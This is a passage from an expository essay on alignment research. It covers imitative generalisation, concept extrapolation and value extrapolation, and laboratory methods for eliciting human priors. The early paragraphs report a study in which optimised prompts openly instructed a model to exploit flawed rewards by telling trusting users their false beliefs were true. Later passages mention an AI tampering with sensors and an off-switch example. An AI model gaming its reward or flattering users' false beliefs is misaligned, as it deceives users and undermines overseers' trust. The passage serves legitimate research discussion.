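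There seems to be no published implementation of the full scheme as of 2026. In June 2026, a reader commenting on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) called imitative generalisation theoretically promising but underspecified, and knew of no empirical work on it. Parts of the idea exist separately. Researchers have fitted priors to human ratings of small sets of rules, and *LaMPP* (2023) takes a prior from a language model, for instance about how rooms are arranged, and combines it with a system that recognises objects. Its tests include training sets in which some combinations of labels are too common or too rare. That prior comes indirectly from human-written text, but the method doesn't search for a Z that people then use to make predictions.

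The experiment by Biddulph and colleagues comes closer to the search for Z*. They wanted to see what a language model learns when its training rewards the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning stores what the model learns in the weights, where nobody can read it, so they left the weights alone and improved the model's written instructions. One model attempts many examples using the current instructions, and a second model looks at the results and rewards and writes better instructions. The process repeats, keeping the instructions that earn the most reward. Whatever the system learns from the data has to end up in text, as in the search for Z*, but the score has no term for how plausible people find that text.

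They tried this in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the reward favoured agreeing with false beliefs when users had trusted AI advice in the past, and correcting false beliefs when users were sceptical. The resulting instructions told the model in plain English to sort users into sceptics and believers and to tell the believers that their suspicions were true. In all three settings, most of the instructions that made the model frequently exploit the reward openly described how to do so. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit the reward at similar rates mentioned the exploit less consistently in their written reasoning. When the researchers had another model delete the instructions that encouraged the exploit, the flawed reward fell and performance on the intended task rose.

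In two of the three settings, reinforcement learning scored higher than any of the written instructions. This could be because some knowledge is hard to put into words, or because the search for instructions was weak. The search found better instructions when the researchers gave it examples from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so at least part of the gap probably came from the search.

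Even after the deletions, some readable instructions led to exploitation that their plain meaning did not suggest. For example, telling the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make it support users' false beliefs with pseudoscience. In imitative generalisation, f learns to respond to Z as people do, so such a phrase would do harm only if it also swayed the people who read it.

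## Extending concepts and values to cases nobody foresaw

People's judgement settles questions of meaning, but an AI system will meet cases that nobody has judged yet. Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later chief researcher at the company Aligned AI, uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept or goal from familiar cases to cases where its usual features no longer occur together.

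### How the concept of death came apart

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as its main example. Before the twentieth century, people counted someone as dead when the heart stopped. A stopped heart was easy to check for, and everything else that mattered about death came with it: the person never responded again and the brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking the next day. A police AI that still used the old definition would count heart transplants as deaths and arrest the surgeons.

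Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the features behind a concept stop occurring together because conditions change or the system learns something new about the world. Franklin and colleagues think this can happen to any concept outside mathematics, because all other concepts refer to collections of correlated features. The table applies three rules for deciding whether someone is dead, which would have agreed in nearly every case a doctor saw in 1850.

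| Case | Dead if the heart has stopped | Dead if brain function has gone | Dead if the person will never wake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in 1850 whose heart stopped an hour ago | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| Transplant patient between hearts | Dead | Alive | Alive |
| Patient on a ventilator with no brain function | Alive | Dead | Dead |
| Future patient, heart beating, whose lost brain function doctors will restore | Alive | Dead | Alive |

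Medicine now mostly defines death by the loss of brain function, which keeps more of what people cared about in the old concept. The last row suggests that this definition may have to change again. Waking up is also an imperfect guide, since a rule based on it would count someone in a permanent coma as dead.

Some concepts extend easily to new cases, while others can reasonably be extended in more than one way. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong points out that a car in a new colour is obviously still a car, whereas the old idea of temperature has split into the quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. An AI can also cause this splintering itself. If its goal is to lower carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors, it could interfere with the sensors, and their readings would no longer reflect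 the carbon dioxide in the air.

### Training a network to find the alternatives

An ordinary classifier learns one rule and does not show that others would also have fitted the training data. Armstrong's group developed ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which looks for several such rules. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the hardest case, where the labelled data contain no counterexample to the wrong rule. The method needs unlabelled examples from the new setting, including some on which the rules disagree.

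Suppose again that every husky in the labelled photographs is on snow. ACE trains two classifiers that both fit these photographs, then runs them on new, unlabelled ones. If they give a photograph probabilities p₁ and p₂ of showing a husky, the probability that the first labels it "husky" and the second "not husky" is p₁ × (1 − p₂). A husky on grass might get 0.7 and 0.4, for a score of 0.42, while a husky on snow might get 0.95 and 0.9, for a score of 0.095. ACE trains each classifier to be more confident in its own answer on the photographs with the highest scores, and does the same for disagreements in the opposite direction. With 1,000 new photographs, and an assumption that the two concepts disagree on at least 10 per cent of them, it would by default use only 50 in each direction for this step. Over many rounds, a slight initial difference can grow into two distinct rules, ideally one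 about the dog and one about the snow.

Other researchers developed similar methods independently. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) introduces DivDis, which also learns several rules that fit the training data and then selects one using a little extra information, such as a few labels from the new setting. DivDis works best when the two concepts are unrelated in the new data, so that they disagree about half the time. Another method, D-BAT, maximises disagreement between the rules.

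Daniels and colleagues compared the three on six image and text datasets while varying how often the concepts disagreed. When they set ACE to assume at least 10 per cent disagreement, it beat the others at a true rate of 10 per cent but got worse as the rate rose. When they set it to assume at least 50 per cent, it did best at rates of 50 per cent and above but poorly at lower rates. ACE therefore needs a roughly correct guess of the disagreement rate in unlabelled data, although they propose ways to estimate it. They also used the true labels to match each classifier to a concept, so their scores measure whether the right rule was among the candidates, not whether anyone could have identified it. In an early test closer to the sensor example, ACE was competitive with existing methods at detecting when a system had tampered with measurements.

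*Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* examined DivDis and D-BAT and found such methods highly sensitive to the unlabelled data. An example Armstrong gives in the AXRP interview helps explain why. In the labelled images, one digit sits above another, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But every curve of every digit is also enough to tell the classes apart, so there are hundreds of possible rules. If the new, unlabelled images show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they show digits cut in half and recombined, a different distinction is useful. Whoever chooses the new images therefore strongly influences which alternatives the method finds.

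Armstrong's group also tried ACE on *CoinRun*, the platform game in which agents learn to run right instead of getting the coin. The agent explored 50 levels, without reward, in which the coin was placed at random. It formed two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training, either reaching the right-hand end or getting the coin. A person can provide the one bit of information needed to choose between them by looking at a picture of success under each hypothesis and picking the correct one. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of test levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for the ordinary agent. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of the two goals without a human choice, got the coin in 65.4 per cent.

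That is a real improvement, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the evidence comes from one simple game tested by the company that owns the method. One bit was enough only because the search had already narrowed the possibilities to two, one of which was right. Armstrong told AXRP that "ask the human" is a stopgap for current systems, and that most of the problem is solved once the right extension is among the candidates.

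### Why watching people is not enough

An AI can't skip the list and learn what people value just by observing them. People make mistakes, so the AI would need further assumptions, as Mindermann and Armstrong showed in 2018 in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

When a woman loses a game of chess, the natural explanation is that she wanted to win and played some bad moves. But she could also have wanted to make exactly those moves and planned perfectly, or had no goal and moved out of habit. She could even have wanted to lose, but been so bad at getting what she wanted that she kept playing decent moves.

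Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her behaviour in every possible situation is a policy π, and an explanation fits if

p(R) = π.

For any R, a planner that ignores R and always outputs π makes this true. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. More observation doesn't help because, by assumption, the AI already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. An AI that pursues one of the reward functions that fit her behaviour could score very badly on her real one.

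Preferring the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it, doesn't rule out the absurd ones. Any explanation that fits contains enough information to work out her policy π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself, and the absurd explanations are nearly that simple. "She does π whatever she wants" requires only π and a short instruction. So does "she gets a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest reward". The explanation on which she wants to lose is about as simple as the natural one, since reversing both the reward and the planner takes only two minus signs. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones, because they contain information about her that her behaviour doesn't.

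A programming language in which the natural explanation is the shortest would avoid this problem, but its designer would already have to know which explanation is natural.

Mindermann and Armstrong call the missing piece a normative assumption, a claim about a person's goals or planning that observation can't supply. For example, we might assume that when people say "I blundered", they usually did. People often agree on when somebody is acting irrationally, so they must share many such assumptions. I think the need for such assumptions is the strongest theoretical argument for using human judgement on questions of meaning, because simplicity and more data cannot replace that judgement. The assumptions may not be hard to supply, since human writing is full of people explaining one another's motives and a language model can learn from it. But somebody still has to decide that those explanations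 count as evidence about what people want.

### From concepts to values

Armstrong returned to the subject, under the name value generalisation, in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026). He thinks extending values is harder than extending scientific concepts. Biologists could drop the idea of a vital force when it stopped being useful. An AI told to avoid human suffering can't drop the concept of suffering, even if it predicts the world better by thinking only about atoms. It has to find something in its new picture of the world to replace the concept.

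Armstrong distinguishes three approaches by where the generalisation comes from. In naive generalisation, the system extends its existing categories in whatever way its training leads it to. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it, so they make the judgements about new cases. In explicit generalisation, the system has its own procedure for extending values, and human oversight helps but is not essential. Armstrong favours the explicit kind because a system might correctly predict what people would want and still not act on it, whereas engineers who have an explicit procedure can build it into the system's goals.

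Nobody has such a procedure yet. Armstrong's plan is for a system to recognise when a case is unfamiliar in a way that matters to its values, work out which features are relevant, reach a decision, and then review it using outside feedback. The police AI would have to notice that a stopped heart in an operating theatre is unlike the stopped hearts it knows, and realise that the relevant feature is whether the patient will recover. Armstrong admits that work on this would probably make AI systems more capable in general, which is itself dangerous. He also concedes that treating all these problems as one is a judgement call.

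Progress would also be difficult to measure. In one of his group's tests, all the pictures of tanks were taken on a cloudy day, and ACE separated "tank" from "dark". But as he points out, a well-trained image model might pass simply because it has seen plenty of tanks in sunshine.

*Concept Extrapolation*, the introduction to Armstrong's earlier posts, describes extending concepts to new cases as a skill that people have to a certain degree and that an aligned AI would need to a higher one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends using the human way of extending concepts as the standard, though he accepts that it may be contingent. Other intelligent beings could agree with us about every fact and every familiar case, and still extend "death" or "suffering" differently without making an error. He holds that our way may still be the one we want. English grammar is also contingent, but someone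 translating into English has to follow it. This is a good defence for questions of meaning only.

Carlsmith separately considers how human-like an AI's motivations need to be for it to be safe. An AI could extend our concepts exactly as we do without caring about them, while one with quite alien motivations could be safe because it reliably refuses to deceive its overseers or seize power. It would have to keep refusing in new situations, but that seems to require far fewer concepts than running the world on our behalf.

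Armstrong doubts that the list stays short. In *Value generalisation theory of change*, the first part of his 2026 argument, he discusses designs that make an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses its off switch. Such an AI wouldn't resist being turned off, but it might melt the switch down to make a commemorative coin. To avoid this, it would have to respect the switch's purpose, which again requires extending a human concept. How much this matters depends on how powerful the system is and how unusual its situations are, so it matters less for an AI that answers questions about tax.

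### When people disagree or have no settled view

All of this assumes there is a human judgement to follow, but in extreme cases there may not be one. People already disagree about what counts as death. New Jersey law, for instance, does not let doctors declare someone dead on the basis of brain function alone if that would violate the person's religious beliefs. Many people have no opinion about stranger cases, such as an imperfect computer copy of a mind, or have one that depends on how the question is worded.

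Armstrong agrees that human values have no true essence. He would accept any extension of them in the family he calls "adequate, and survivable". His favourite example of a successful extension is the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Many of the men who signed the Declaration of Independence would have rejected that extension, which makes the example awkward for anyone who wants to settle such questions by asking people. A commenter on one of his posts raised the same difficulty about the future, arguing that cyborgs and uploaded people would extend their values differently from present-day humans.

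Rohin Shah, the safety researcher who debated Irving about judging a large Z, proposed that a well-motivated AI could avoid having to solve any of this by asking people what they want. It would explain the options and their consequences, and where the answer depended on the wording, it would ask people how they wanted the question to be put. Armstrong responds in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* that even knowing when to ask takes knowledge of human values. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is a pointless question unless there is a cat between the robot and the wall. He adds that the AI also has to interpret the answers, which brings back the problem of the chess player.

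In the comments, a defender of asking replied that Alice can help Bob without knowing how he would extend his values, and that she could probably help an alien too, making some mistakes but no catastrophic ones. Armstrong doubted that she could help the alien, because without a theory of its mind she would be projecting human assumptions onto it. The commenter answered that she would learn the theory first and be very careful until she had. I find this fairly convincing for AI systems that have learned from a vast amount of human writing, since they start out knowing more about us than Alice knows about the alien.

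A harder objection, from Armstrong (2026), is that "uncoerced" and "informed" are themselves concepts that need extending. An accurate list of where every atom will be wouldn't inform anyone, so the AI has to summarise, and someone has to decide what is important enough to include. Threatening a person with a gun is clearly coercion, but most parents would want to hear "do this or your child dies, no time to explain" if it were true, provided the AI hadn't caused the emergency or let it develop. Asking people how they want to be asked helps with cases they can imagine, but less with new forms of pressure they have no view on yet.

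The other main reply is to act conservatively. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, suggested that an AI should do only what typical people would recognise as good, and do nothing if there is too much risk of a result they would find weird. Armstrong objects that an action can look ordinary but work in a strange way, such as a persuasive video whose colours happen to hypnotise one particular viewer. Byrnes answered that the AI would compare the whole plan, as it understood it, with its own concept of being helpful and following norms, rather than rely on people to judge how the action looks from outside. That would rule out the video if the concept were good enough, which depends on how the AI extends it to new cases. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, for example when a self-driving car has stopped on a railway line.

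A conservative AI could also combine the candidate extensions instead of choosing one. Suppose it has 100 units to spend, and each unit spent on art is worth 10 under one candidate, while each unit spent on medicine is worth 1 under the other. If the AI maximises the sum of the two scores, it spends everything on art. If it maximises the sum of their logarithms, which builds in diminishing returns, it spends 50 on each. Armstrong argues that most ways of balancing our values would give us a good world, because hardly anybody wants a world without art or one without people.

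Compromising between candidate extensions doesn't work when they are opposites. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave the example of wanting a high bank balance. This could extend to always wanting it high, or to wanting it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Armstrong said that an AI extending Filan's values should ignore the reversal, as we ignore "grue", because Filan's behaviour gives no evidence of it. When Filan asked how a program would know to do that, Armstrong appealed partly to simplicity, but more to the fact that none of our other values reverse like this and that people would reject such a reversal if asked. He acknowledged that this second kind of evidence needs an assumption connecting what people say with what they value, as his own 2018 result requires.

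So the conservative method also needs a human prior to decide which extensions to include in the compromise. People agree closely enough to exclude the blockchain rule, but they disagree about the moral status of an embryo, and each side rejects the other's extension. An AI can't work out whose judgement to use by averaging the answers or rephrasing the question.

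## Laboratory methods for collecting people's judgements of extrapolation

To give models a human prior, researchers need to find out what that prior is. Psychologists have worked for decades on elicitation, which means getting people's judgements in a form that researchers can measure or train a model on. The materials are mostly simple, such as a curve that stops halfway across a graph, or a film that has earned a certain amount so far. These studies can show which continuation people find natural, how much they agree and how easily their answers shift. They can't show whether a model trained on the answers would generalise better, and they can test whether people are right only where the experimenter knows the correct answer.

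### Gaussian processes and their kernels

The most direct method is to show people part of a curve and ask them to continue it. Turning their answers into a prior is harder, and much recent work does it with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. For any set of positions along the horizontal axis, a Gaussian process gives the curve's heights a joint bell-shaped distribution. It is defined mainly by its kernel, a function that takes two positions and returns the covariance of the heights there, or how strongly they rise and fall together. A kernel with high covariance between neighbouring positions puts most of the probability on smooth curves. Other kernels favour straight lines or repeating waves.

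A common choice is the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ² sets how far curves vary from their average height, and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between two heights falls with distance. Suppose two learners have each seen the same single point, 20 units above the average height, and must guess the height 6 units to its right. If the first learner's length-scale is 2, the correlation between the two heights is about 0.01, so the best guess is only 0.2 above the average. If the second learner's is 11, the correlation is 0.86 and the best guess is about 17 above. Both learners fit the point perfectly, and their guesses differ only because their kernels have different length-scales.

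Statisticians normally fit a kernel to data. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, fitted kernels to people's answers. Everyone sees the same part of a curve, y, and each person j supplies a continuation, y*ⱼ. For any candidate kernel k, the Gaussian process gives the probability of each continuation in light of what the person saw. The researchers multiply these probabilities across all W people,

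p(y*₁ | y, k) × p(y*₂ | y, k) × … × p(y*_W | y, k),

and adjust the kernel until the product is as large as possible. With enough answers they can also skip the formula for the kernel and compute directly how people's answers at each pair of positions vary together.

The method assumes that each answer is a random draw from the person's posterior, and that everyone has the same posterior. Wilson and colleagues concede that the second assumption is not entirely correct, but they wanted to know what people have in common. The method also needs several answers to the same problem. In a simulation where they knew the true kernel, they could detect the rapid wiggles it produced from a single continuation, but needed more continuations to detect the slower pattern.

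### What people did with the curves

In one experiment, 20 people recruited online extended a series of curves generated from a kernel whose correlations fade slowly with distance, then saw the first curve again at the end. Their answers varied a lot at first and became more confident. The kernel inferred from their answers gave distant points even more influence than the true kernel did, which suggests that people expect long-range patterns. An RBF kernel fitted to the curve alone missed these patterns and treated some of the real variation as noise. Another ten people saw more complex curves with a linear trend. They came to expect the trend, and their predictions became more alike.

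Standard kernels failed most clearly on two problems, in which 40 people continued a sawtooth and a flight of steps. Given the same stretch of sawtooth, a Gaussian process with a flexible standard kernel soon fell back to its average height. One group of people continued the teeth, as did curves generated from the kernel inferred from that group. On the steps, the RBF kernel captured hardly any structure, while the kernel inferred from the more careful-looking answers produced further steps. Wilson and colleagues estimated the inferred kernels from answers to the same problems they used for the comparison, so the result shows that a Gaussian process can express what people did. It is weaker evidence that the same kernel would predict their answers to a new problem.

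People also disagreed with each other, and their answers to the sawtooth fell into three clusters. For the steps, Wilson and colleagues sorted the answers by time taken and by how much the curves varied. Answers that took between 50 and 200 seconds and stayed within 3 units looked reasonable, while many of the rest swung wildly up and down. Some of those people were probably careless, but researchers who remove answers because they look unreasonable add their own prior to the data.

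In a further task, people saw five points and seven curves through them, and ranked the curves by how well they explained the points. Over 200 rankings, 37 per cent of first places went to the curve with the length-scale that made the data most probable. The curve that had generated the points got between 15 and 18 per cent, about the same as each of two simpler curves, and the three most complicated curves got few first places. People agreed more that the complicated curves were wrong than on which of the others was best. If this holds for other materials, a human prior would be more useful for excluding absurd rules than for choosing between plausible ones.

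Ratings are easier to collect than drawings. Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions* (2015), paid 47 people £1 each to look at 50 scatter plots and rate, from 0 to 100, how well they could predict a new point. Smoothness raised the ratings more than noise lowered them, so a smooth but noisy curve could seem more predictable than a jagged one without noise. A Gaussian process makes the same qualitative prediction, but its theoretical error correlated with the ratings at only −0.34, leaving nearly nine tenths of the variation unexplained. A rating measures how confident someone is about continuing a curve but doesn't show how they would continue it.

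### How quickly expectations move

A kernel measured in the laboratory may partly reflect what people saw a few minutes earlier. In two experiments in *Learning to Learn Functions*, Li, Callaway and colleagues (2023) trained two groups on ten graphs each and then tested both on the same graphs. In the first, with 81 people, the training graphs were identical except that one group's were 50 units higher, and that group's test predictions were about 7 units higher. In the second, with 105 people, one group trained on rising trends and the other on falling ones. When shown a single point, which gives no information about slope, each group tended to predict the kind of trend it had trained on.

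The third experiment, with 100 people, used the two length-scales from the worked example, 2 and 11. Away from the data, people trained on the short length-scale tended to return to the average height, while people trained on the long one tended to continue the pattern. On some graphs the answers within a group formed two clumps, one near the average and one along the extended curve, and some individuals switched between these strategies. The mean of such answers can be a height that almost nobody would have chosen. Anyone who trains a model on people's continuations should therefore keep the individual answers, not just their mean, and decide beforehand which examples people see first.

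These judgements are cheap to collect. In the first of these experiments, each person made 19 predictions for $0.45 plus a bonus of up to $0.20, or about 2.4 to 3.4 cents per prediction. At that rate, a million predictions would cost roughly $24,000 to $34,000, which a company that trains large models could easily afford. But each prediction took one click on a small graph. Judging whether a page of assumptions is plausible takes far longer, and there is no established kernel for pages of text.

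### Iterated learning and why it finds the prior

Another method, iterated learning, doesn't require fitting a formula to people's answers. One person sees some data and forms a hypothesis. The experimenter generates new data from that hypothesis and shows them to the next person, and so on down the chain. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that under certain conditions the chain settles on the prior that the participants share.

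Their argument assumes that each person picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose each hypothesis h occurs with its prior probability p(h) at some point in the chain. It generates data d with probability p(d | h), so the pair occurs with probability p(d | h) × p(h). By Bayes' rule, choosing a new hypothesis from the posterior p(h | d) leaves the probabilities of all such pairs unchanged, so h still occurs with probability p(h). Once the chain has reached the prior, it therefore stays there. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't fall into a fixed cycle, it will converge to the prior from any starting point. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

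Take two hypotheses, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2. Each person sees one observation, which favours the hypothesis that generated it by 0.7 to 0.3. If the last person believed A, the next one sees an observation favouring A with probability 0.7, and then chooses B with probability 0.06/0.62, or 0.097. With probability 0.3 the observation favours B, and the person then chooses B with probability 0.14/0.38, or 0.368. The probability of switching from A to B is therefore

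0.7 × 0.097 + 0.3 × 0.368 = 0.178.

The same calculation gives 0.713 for switching from B to A. The chain settles when switches in the two directions are equally likely, which happens when A has probability 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.178 equals 0.2 × 0.713. It settles quickly. If the first person believes B, the next three people believe A with probabilities 0.713, 0.791 and 0.799.

But people may not choose in proportion to the posterior. The table shows how the same chain would behave if they chose in other ways.

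| How each person answers | Final probability of A |
|---|---|
| Draws from the posterior | 0.80 |
| Counts each observation as half an observation, then draws | 0.81 |
| Ignores the prior, then draws | 0.50 |
| Always picks the more probable hypothesis | 1.00 |

In the last row everybody ends up choosing A, because A is still more probable than B (0.63 to 0.37) after an observation that favours B. A researcher who took this chain at face value would conclude that people consider B impossible. Giving the data too little weight hardly harms the measurement here, but always choosing the best guess ruins it.

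### Film takings, poems and Pharaohs

Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky first used such chains on curves in 2007. They started some chains with a falling line, some with a U-shaped curve and some with random points, and after eight generations all had reached a straight rising line. The result matches earlier findings on which relationships people learn most easily. It could also mean that tired participants drift towards whatever is easy.

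Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) dealt with that objection in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, a study where the real distributions were known. They asked 35 people in Australia and Louisiana to predict eight everyday quantities, including a film's total box-office takings from the amount so far, a man's age at death from his current age, and the length of a Pharaoh's reign. Each person answered 20 questions about each quantity, with all 160 mixed together. A person told that a film had taken $40 million might predict a total of $100 million. The next question about films would then give a random amount between zero and $100 million as the takings so far.

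Chains began from five different values, and the starting value made no detectable difference after one to four questions. Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the last ten answers in each chain with the true distributions for six of the quantities. Film takings, for example, have a long tail, with many films earning little and a few earning enormous amounts, whereas lifespans cluster around a middle value. People's answers reproduced these differences. Tiredness can't explain this, because a tired person would have drifted the same way on every quantity.

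A Bayesian model that used the true distributions as its priors and drew its answers from the posterior matched the shape of people's answers well. The squared correlation between the model's quantiles and people's averaged 0.93, and ranged from 0.79 for the running times of films to 0.99 for takings and reigns. This figure somewhat overstates the match, because it can be high even when one distribution is more spread out than the other. Compared directly with the true distributions, people's answers had the wrong spread for takings and reigns, and a somewhat wrong shape for running times and cake baking times.

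The study also tested how much each person knew. Under a rival theory, each person remembers about two examples of each quantity, and only the average over many people looks well informed. Someone who relied on two remembered films would soon give the same total every time. But 34 of the 35 people gave higher totals for films that had already earned more, even late in the chain. People behaved as if they used roughly the right prior and drew their answers from the posterior, though Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that the experiment can't separate the prior from the way people choose an answer, because it measures neither.

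Chains need no assumption about the form of the prior, but they require many answers, and Lewandowsky and colleagues excluded the first half of every chain when they examined where it had settled. The experimenter must also be able to generate new data from any answer. This is easy when the answer is a number, but how to do it is much less clear when the answer is a theory of why wars start. A chain also produces each hypothesis roughly in proportion to its prior probability, so it almost never produces the absurd rules that a human prior is meant to exclude.

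### Asking for a whole distribution

A person's best guess may not show how they would revise it after seeing new evidence. Suppose two people both expect a third of the chips in a bag to be red. The first thinks the bag is nearly all one colour, probably blue, while the second thinks it is a mixture with somewhat more blue than red. After seeing one red chip, the first might raise her estimate to over 70 per cent, and the second to only 43 per cent.

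Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) had people draw their beliefs as a histogram in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*. Its eleven bars stood for the possible proportions of red chips, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and their heights had to add up to 100 per cent. In the main condition of the first experiment, 107 people drew their prior, saw four red chips and one blue, and drew a posterior. They could then look at as many more chips as they liked before drawing a third histogram. Everyone received 60 pence.

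The average prior was nearly flat, with a small peak at half red and half blue, but individuals drew many different shapes. Drawing a prior first did not noticeably change what people drew afterwards. Howe and colleagues worked out how much weight each person gave to the prior and to the chips. After five chips, about half the participants almost completely ignored the prior they had just drawn, and only 18 per cent gave it close to full weight. About half gave the chips less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

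In a later experiment, some people were given a prior described as an earlier participant's work, and others drew their own. The two priors were nearly identical on average, but 26 per cent of those given a prior ignored it, compared with 44 per cent of those who drew one. So a histogram measures the prior people state, which they may not use. A chain comes closer to measuring the prior they use, because it depends only on how they respond to data. The stated and used priors could differ a lot for a bag of chips, where most people have no settled expectation and invent one when asked. They might differ less for lifespans or films, where the 2009 chains suggest that people draw on what they know.

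This is a reason to collect both kinds of judgement for imitative generalisation, because a plausibility rating that people disregard when they reason could lead the search to the wrong background material Z. Histograms would be impractical for rating Z itself. Howe and colleagues restricted themselves to one unknown quantity, for which eleven bars are enough, but the same grid needs 121 bars for two quantities and 161,051 for five.

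### Language models in place of people

Language models might stand in for human participants, since they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and are cheap to query. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) modelled their method on the earlier human experiments and ran GPT-4 through 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. For all six everyday quantities tested, GPT-4's most common answers matched those of people. Its priors about cause and effect also looked similar to human ones. Zhu and Griffiths suggested that researchers could use a language model's prior as a first guess at the human one.

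Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's answers with the human results by eye, because the human results were available only as published graphs. The distributions sometimes differed even where the most common answers agreed, and they differed most for the lengths of Pharaohs' reigns. People overestimate those reigns, apparently because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's answers were more realistic, which makes them a worse guide to what people believe. GPT-4's training data may also have included descriptions of some of the human experiments.

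For coin tosses, the chains ended with GPT-4 predicting nearly all heads or nearly all tails. People's chains had done the same, and Zhu and Griffiths took this to reflect a shared prior. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. A respondent with no prior at all might see 3 heads in 10 tosses and predict 30 in the next 100. The experimenter then simulates ten tosses of a coin with that bias, which might give 2 heads or 5, and the respondent copies the new proportion. The proportion drifts from round to round until a simulation gives 0 or 10 heads, after which it can no longer change. Every chain therefore ends at an extreme, which looks like a belief that all coins are completely biased.

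Cui and Yu distinguish sampling from copying by varying the starting point. A chain that samples from a posterior ends up with the same distribution wherever it starts, whereas 30 per cent of the copyist's chains will end at all heads if they start from 3 heads in 10, and 80 per cent if they start from 8. Of the six language models they tested, GPT-4o mini behaved like the copyist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around half heads from every start, while GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads. On questions about life expectancy, all six models reached a stable distribution regardless of the start. A model can therefore seem to sample on one task and copy on another, so researchers would have to repeat the test for every new kind of question.

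The same check applies to people, and the study of everyday quantities passed it, since its five starting values soon made no difference. Passing isn't proof, however, because in the example with hypotheses A and B, people who always pick the more probable hypothesis end up at A from either start.

The method of inferring a kernel from answers also works on language models. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026, *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*) gave models up to 49 points from a curve as text and asked for the height at a new position. The roughest kernel best fitted the predictions of Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights, even when the curve was smooth. Part of this result comes from the method, because rough kernels spread their probability widely and so penalise any prediction less. When Akata and colleagues ran the same analysis on predictions from a smooth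 Gaussian process, the rough kernel again fitted best. After a correction, smoother kernels did better in some cases, but among versions of the smooth kernel, shorter length-scales still fitted the models' predictions better than longer ones.

People in Wilson and colleagues' study leaned towards smooth curves and long-range patterns, so these models might be poor stand-ins for people on this task. This is weak evidence, because people saw graphs while the models saw lists of numbers, and Akata and colleagues did not test any people. More generally, researchers asked people in order to avoid depending on how a network happens to generalise, and using a language model as the respondent brings back that problem wherever nobody has checked its answers against human ones.

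A small number of human answers might be enough to fine-tune a model. Akata and colleagues fine-tuned their models on curves generated from a smooth kernel, and the models' predictions moved towards that kernel. A kernel inferred from a few dozen people's answers could likewise generate as many training curves as needed. Neither study tried this, and the model would also reproduce any mistakes in the kernel.

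## Laboratory evidence of where people extrapolate wrongly

A model fitted to people's extrapolations would also learn their mistakes. Psychologists have found several mistakes that most people make in the same direction, so collecting more answers does not cancel them out. Data can correct such mistakes on factual questions, but on questions of meaning, an extrapolation that seems odd may be what people mean.

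### Exponential growth

When people extrapolate exponential growth, their answers are usually far too low, a tendency called exponential-growth bias. Suppose a quantity has just doubled from 0.5 to 1. If it doubles six more times, it will reach 64, but a straight line through the last two points rises by 0.5 at each step and reaches only 4.

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The test took place in March 2020, when Covid-19 had closed the country's schools and most of its shops. In one version of the problem, a country has 974 cases of a disease, the number grows by 26 per cent a day, and the student has to say how many people will be infected in 30 days. The answer is about a million, but the median reply was 15,000.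 If the country had instead added 253 cases every day, as it did on the first day, the total would be about 8,600, so the median reply was much closer to a straight-line extrapolation than to the correct answer.

Other students got the same problem in different words. Some read that cases double every three days, which is the same growth rate, and some had to say how long it would take to reach a million cases.

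| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until a million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until a million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Students did even worse at estimating how many cases slowing the disease would prevent. Measures that cut growth from 26 to 9 per cent a day would prevent about 986,000 cases within the 30 days. Among students who were shown growth rates, the median estimate was 8,600.

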